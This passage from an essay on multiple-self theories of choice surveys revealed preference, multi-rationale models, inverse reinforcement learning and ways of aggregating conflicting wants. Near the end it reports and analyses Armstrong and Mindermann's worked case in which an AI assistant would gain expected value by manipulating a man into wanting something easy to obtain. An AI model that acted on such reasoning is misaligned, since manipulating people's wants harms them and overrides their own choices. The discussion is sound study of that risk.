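| ABC (37%), BCA (27%), CAB (26%), CBA (10%) | The same rule |
| ABC and CBA | CBA decides between A and C, and ABC decides everything else |
| ACB and BCA | BCA decides between C and one other hotel, and ACB decides everything else |
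| None | She rules out C whenever B is available, then prefers A to B and C to A |

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe the procedure in the last row. Their traveller first eliminates any hotel that costs more and has fewer stars than another on the list, and then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. If B is cheaper than C and has more stars, the traveller eliminates C whenever B has a room.

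These differences would matter to a friend who wanted to book her a hotel that suited all her selves reasonably well. If her selves rank the hotels ABC and CBA, B is the natural compromise because neither ranks it last. If they rank them ACB and BCA, the compromise is C.

The second row also shows that an agent can have a want that her choices don't reveal. Adding the CBA self, with suitable weights for the others, leaves all four choices unchanged, so she could have had that self for years without it showing in these choices.

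### How many selves a theory may use

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) studies people who act on one ranking at a time and switch rankings according to what is on offer, as in the third and fourth rows. It proves that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices among N options. With three hotels there are 24 possible patterns, because the woman can choose either hotel in each of the three pairs and any hotel from the full list. A single ranking can produce only 6 of these patterns, but two rankings can produce all 24.

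They also proved that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain falls towards zero. So if two rankings explained someone's choices among many options, that would be a real discovery about the person.

The smallest number of rankings that can explain an agent's choices is sometimes a good guide to what the agent wants. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two rankings explain his choices, and the switch makes sense if frog's legs on the menu suggest a better kitchen.

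In other cases the smallest number of rankings is misleading. Amartya Sen describes a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. With 8 slices, the method needs three rankings to explain her choices, and with 16 it needs four. A simpler explanation is that she likes cake and doesn't want to look greedy. For a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale, the method would need more than 40 rankings if there were 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a better explanation may be that he tries to balance two directly opposed considerations every time. Their method cannot produce that explanation, because it assumes that a single ranking determines each choice.

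In *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, Green and Hojman (2015) allow all the selves to influence every choice, with different weights. They consider voting rules that treat all options alike and are monotonic, which means that rising in a self's ranking never hurts an option. They prove that under almost every such rule, each possible pattern of choices can be produced by some set of weights. Choices alone therefore cannot refute the theory. Green and Hojman think this may be a strength, since experimenters have observed every type of pattern that is possible with three options.

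The theory becomes testable if it limits the person to two selves. Green and Hojman give the example of someone dividing a dollar with a stranger, who can keep all of it, three quarters or half. Given any two of these options, he keeps the larger share, but given all three, he keeps three quarters. Suppose he has a selfish self with a weight of 0.6 and a generous self with the opposite ranking and a weight of 0.4. The selfish self decides every pair because it has more weight. With three options, suppose each self gives 1 point to its first choice, 0.7 to its second and 0 to its third, multiplied by its weight. Keeping everything then scores 0.6, keeping half scores 0.4, and keeping three quarters scores 0.7 because both selves rank it second.

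Two selves cannot produce the traveller's circle under these rules. The self with more weight wins every disagreement about a pair, so her choices within pairs always follow that self's ranking. Two selves also cannot make her pick the hotel that loses to each of the others in pairs when all three are available. These restrictions exclude 12 of the 24 patterns. But two selves can easily explain the circle if they take turns, as in Kalai and colleagues' model, so the number of selves means little unless we also specify how they decide.

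Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, reach a similar conclusion about theories in which each self has a utility function. Even a complete theory of how the selves combine typically has no testable implications unless it limits how many there are. They measure how irrational someone is by counting violations of a standard condition, that a person who picks an option from a list also picks it from any shorter version of the list that still includes it. The traveller violates this when she picks A from all three hotels but C from A and C. The number of violations a theory is sure to explain rises linearly with the number of selves it allows. In an earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), they say that a theory usually needs at most five selves ("reasons") for each violation ("mistake"), provided the rule for combining the selves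 doesn't depend on the scale of their utilities.

Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves. The experimenters didn't have to infer this from the choices of the hungry and thirsty mice, because they had withheld food and water themselves. Nobody has an equally good reason to say that Bob has two relevant selves at Christmas dinner rather than five.

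An observer can still draw some conclusions about what would help or harm a person without knowing which selves the person has. Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, treat choice as a compromise among conflicting preferences and work out every set of preferences that would explain the person's choices. They then use these sets to bound how much a change would help or harm the person.

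The traveller's circle gives a simple example of a bound. Suppose her selves choose between each pair of options by weighted majority vote, whatever the weights. Since she picks A over B, selves with more than half the weight must prefer A, but not all of them can. Each self can agree with at most two of her three choices between pairs, so the shares of the weight that agree with each choice add up to no more than 2. The other two shares each exceed a half, which leaves less than 1 for A over B. Moving her from B to A would therefore please selves with most of the weight and disappoint some others. This is true whichever selves she has, but it doesn't tell us how much each one gains or loses.

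### The same behaviour with opposite wants

So far we have assumed that each self tries to get what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers the reward that the behaviour aims at. Researchers hope to use such methods to teach AI systems what people want.

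Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

If Bob eats the chicken, he may be a rational planner with a reward of 1 for eating and 0 for refusing. He may also be an anti-rational planner, who always picks the action with the lowest reward, with −1 for eating and 0 for refusing. Or he may be an indifferent planner, who eats whatever the rewards are, with 0 for both. All three would eat, but an assistant trying to help Bob should serve the first more chicken, keep it away from the second and do nothing in particular for the third.

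Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help, because one can extend each pair to cover them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, and the problem remains. Rubinstein and Salant describe the economists' version of the problem, in which a man consistently acts to minimise his own happiness. His choices fit a ranking perfectly, but that ranking is the reverse of what he wants.

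Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for Bob's behaviour is 1,000 lines long. Applying the planner to the reward produces the behaviour, so a program for any pair that fits Bob cannot be much shorter than 1,000 lines. The pair with the indifferent planner needs only those 1,000 lines and a few more to make the planner ignore the reward. The simplest pairs with rational and anti-rational planners are nearly as short, since the reward function can give whatever Bob does a higher number than the alternatives for the rational planner, or a lower one for the anti-rational planner.

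A realistic account of Bob would have to describe what he cares about and how much each of his biases distorts his choices. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this takes more lines. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would have to include such details.

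Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity doesn't pick out the realistic account. If a realistic planner and reward turned out to be the shortest way to produce Bob's behaviour, the indifferent planner could be the same program with a few lines added. Reversing the signs in any realistic account also takes only a few more lines, and gives a Bob with the opposite wants and the opposite skill at pursuing them. The argument does depend on the programming language, because somebody could design one in which the realistic account was a single symbol, but they would have to know the realistic account first.

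### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, and they want researchers to find the smallest set of these assumptions that would be enough to solve it.

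Many programs that infer people's preferences assume that people are rational apart from random errors, so they choose better options more often. This works badly when errors are systematic. Suppose a man plans every morning to work in the evening and then drinks instead, as John Cheever did. Random errors would not favour drink every night, so the program would infer that he prefers drinking. In 2015 Evans and colleagues tried programs that inferred a person's preferences and biases together, including the hyperbolic discounting that Ainslie describes. Such a program can attribute the drinking to how close the drink was and infer that the man values the work more.

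This is a better prediction of what he will do if he can commit himself in the morning. However, the discount curve doesn't show that his morning preference is the real one and his evening preference is a mistake. In Ainslie's account, both are interests of the same man, so a programmer who calls one of them a bias has already decided that the other is the one that counts.

People's assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and experiments in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. So Bob's view of which of his choices were mistakes is useful evidence, but it may depend on when and how one asks him.

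Biology could supply firmer assumptions about some wants. Evolution makes it very unlikely that a thirsty mouse that drinks actually hates water and is just very bad at avoiding it. It doesn't support a similar assumption about a want like veganism. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, what people want is not the same as what evolution favoured.

We could also try to work out what an agent wants by looking inside it. Suppose Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, which only one very unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting as if he had that hand, but Alice stays in. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could inspect the program to see which calculation she had made.

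We can work out what an agent wants from its program only if the program's parts represent what their names suggest, and neurons don't come with such names. Richman and colleagues' recordings from mice couldn't by themselves distinguish a goal of drinking from some other state that led to drinking, so the evidence from biology has to make that distinction.

### What a rebound adds

The hotel choices came in no particular order, but what someone does after a choice can reveal more than the choice itself. Suppose two men each choose tea over coffee on Monday, and neither can get coffee again until Saturday. That day, one of them walks ten minutes to a café for a cup, while the other stays at home. In weeks when both can get coffee freely, neither would walk that far. If people generally go after what they want, this suggests that the man who walked to the café still wanted coffee after choosing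 against it. Monday's choice alone could not distinguish him from the other man.

These inferences all assume that people go after what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a situation can include everything that has happened to the agent, so their result covers rebounds too. After five days without coffee, a man who hates it but acts against his own wants would also walk to the café, and so would a man who is indifferent to it but walks there automatically.

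Even if we grant the assumption, several explanations remain. The first man may want coffee more than he did on Monday, or he may be tired of tea. *The Dynamics of Action* predicts both. We could tell them apart by measuring how far he would walk for each drink. If the distance for coffee rises from five minutes to ten while the distance for tea stays at six, he wants coffee more than he did. But if he has also become lazier or more restless over the week, both distances will be misleading.

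A rebound also doesn't show that the want belongs to a separate self. Bob's square-root utility function would lead him to make amends even if he had no parts. And if he does have parts, his conduct may not reveal which ones, because an agent of the kind Lee and colleagues study can be divided in many ways.

Adding history also makes the theory of selves more flexible. The traveller's choices among three hotels can follow 24 patterns when she has just stayed at A and 24 when she hasn't, giving 576 combinations. Almost any monotonic voting rule can explain all of them if the weights of her selves can change freely between the two cases. We can learn about her selves from a rebound only if we have a rule for how their weights change from one choice to the next, like the rule for the strengths of wants in *The Dynamics of Action*.

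Persistence can help identify wants only if we already have a theory of how wants persist. Even then, it doesn't settle which wants should count, since a smoker's craving for cigarettes and wish to quit can both keep returning.

### Combining the wants, or leaving them alone

Stuart Armstrong later proposed a way to turn a person's conflicting preferences into one utility function for an AI to pursue. He starts with partial preferences, which are simple comparisons that a person makes while imagining how things might go. A smoker may like the thought of a cigarette after dinner, and later like the thought of climbing stairs without losing his breath. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the proposal as sorting the partial preferences by level, then combining them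 from the top down and updating the procedure after each level.

Suppose a smoker's wish for a cigarette has a strength of 6 and his wish for health has a strength of 4. He also has a higher-level preference that his cravings count for half as much as they do. This reduces the wish for a cigarette to 3, so health wins. But if he also dislikes how much he worries about his health, and wants his wish for health to count for half as much too, that wish falls to 2 and the cigarette wins again. The outcome depends on how strong each higher-level preference is and on the procedure for combining them.

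Armstrong accepts this, describing the utility function as something the procedure constructs rather than discovers in the person. He aims for an adequate result, not a perfect one. This fits the argument he and Mindermann made earlier, since the procedure supplies assumptions that behaviour cannot. But two reasonable procedures could construct different functions for the same smoker, and the smoker would have no true preference to decide between them.

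The philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers conflicts between a person's values at different times. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he recalls the long period he spent deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He argues that he should treat himself as a group of selves with different values. In his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he proposes that a person should use her current beliefs about the likely results, but judge those results by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves.

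Suppose a woman now values a child-free life at 6 and parenthood at 2. If she stayed child-free, she would go on valuing it at 6. If she became a parent, she would come to value parenthood at 8. Leaving out her past selves, let *w* be the weight of her present self:

- becoming a parent: 2*w* + 8(1 − *w*)
- staying child-free: 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6

If *w* is a half, parenthood scores 5 and she should stay child-free. If *w* is a quarter, it scores 6.5 and she should have the child. The two options score the same when *w* is a third.

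The decision therefore depends on both the weights and the scale. If one unit of value for the parent is worth only half a unit for the woman as she is now, the 8 counts as 4 and no weight favours parenthood. Pettigrew also answers the objection that the result can depend on how finely one divides the possible outcomes. He recommends describing them in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves cares about.

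His proposal gives a losing want some weight in the decision even if it won't last. The woman's present wish to remain child-free therefore counts, although she expects to lose it. Macintosh would have her decide by her present preferences alone.

The economist Robert Sugden avoids weighing wants. In "The Opportunity Criterion" (2004), he proposes judging a person's situation by what she can choose, whether or not her preferences are coherent. More opportunity is better because she is more likely to be able to get whatever she turns out to want. We don't need to know how many selves the traveller has to conclude that she is better off in a town with all three hotels than in a town with only A and B.

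However, the criterion often can't rank two sets of options, such as a town with hotels A and B and a town with only C. It also conflicts with the wishes of people who want fewer options. Gul and Pesendorfer's drinker would pay to keep whisky out of the house, but by Sugden's criterion, removing it deprives him of an opportunity. Sugden has in mind a person who treats whatever he chooses, at any time, as his own choice, including the evening's drink. A man who takes Antabuse in the morning doesn't think of his evening self's choices that way. The criterion also doesn't settle whether the chance to take Antabuse expands his opportunities overall, because it adds an option in the morning by taking one away in the evening.

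### Helpers that change what people want

These proposals face a harder case when whoever is trying to satisfy a person's wants can also change them. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Pettigrew discusses a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for governments that steer people towards certain choices. Under this test, the steering is legitimate if the people steered judge that it made them better off. L. A. Paul and Sunstein later noticed that if a policy leads someone into an experience that changes her values, such as parenthood, she may approve of the policy afterwards only because of that change.

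Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar problem for AI systems. Suppose an assistant can leave a man's wants alone and do at most 10 points' worth of good for him, or manipulate him into pursuing something easy to obtain. His life would then be worth 100 points by the new standard and 5 by his original one. If the assistant thinks there is even a 10 per cent chance that the new standard is his real one, manipulation has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, which is more than the 10 points from leaving his wants alone. It therefore has a reason to manipulate him even though it thinks the new want is probably not his own.

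Armstrong's synthesis offers some protection, because it builds the utility function from the preferences a person has at one time or over a short period. If the assistant does this before it acts, any wants it later creates in the man don't affect the utility function. But neither do wants he develops by himself, so someone has to decide when to repeat the procedure.

Under Pettigrew's proposal, the answer depends on the weights. If the man's manipulated future self has a weight of a tenth, the sum is the same as the assistant's, and manipulation is the better choice. One could give no weight to selves that result from manipulation, but that requires a way to tell manipulation from ordinary influences such as parenthood, which also change people. Manipulation doesn't violate Sugden's criterion as long as the man keeps all his options, even if the assistant has made sure that he will never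 want most of them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that part of the trouble is taking preferences as the starting point. It criticises approaches that model people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences and define rational agency as maximising expected utility. It argues that preferences are not basic, either as a description of people or as a standard for how to treat them. If so, a helper should ask the traveller what she looks for in a hotel before working out how many selves she has. She might reply that she never pays more for fewer stars, which would explain why she rules out C whenever B has a room.
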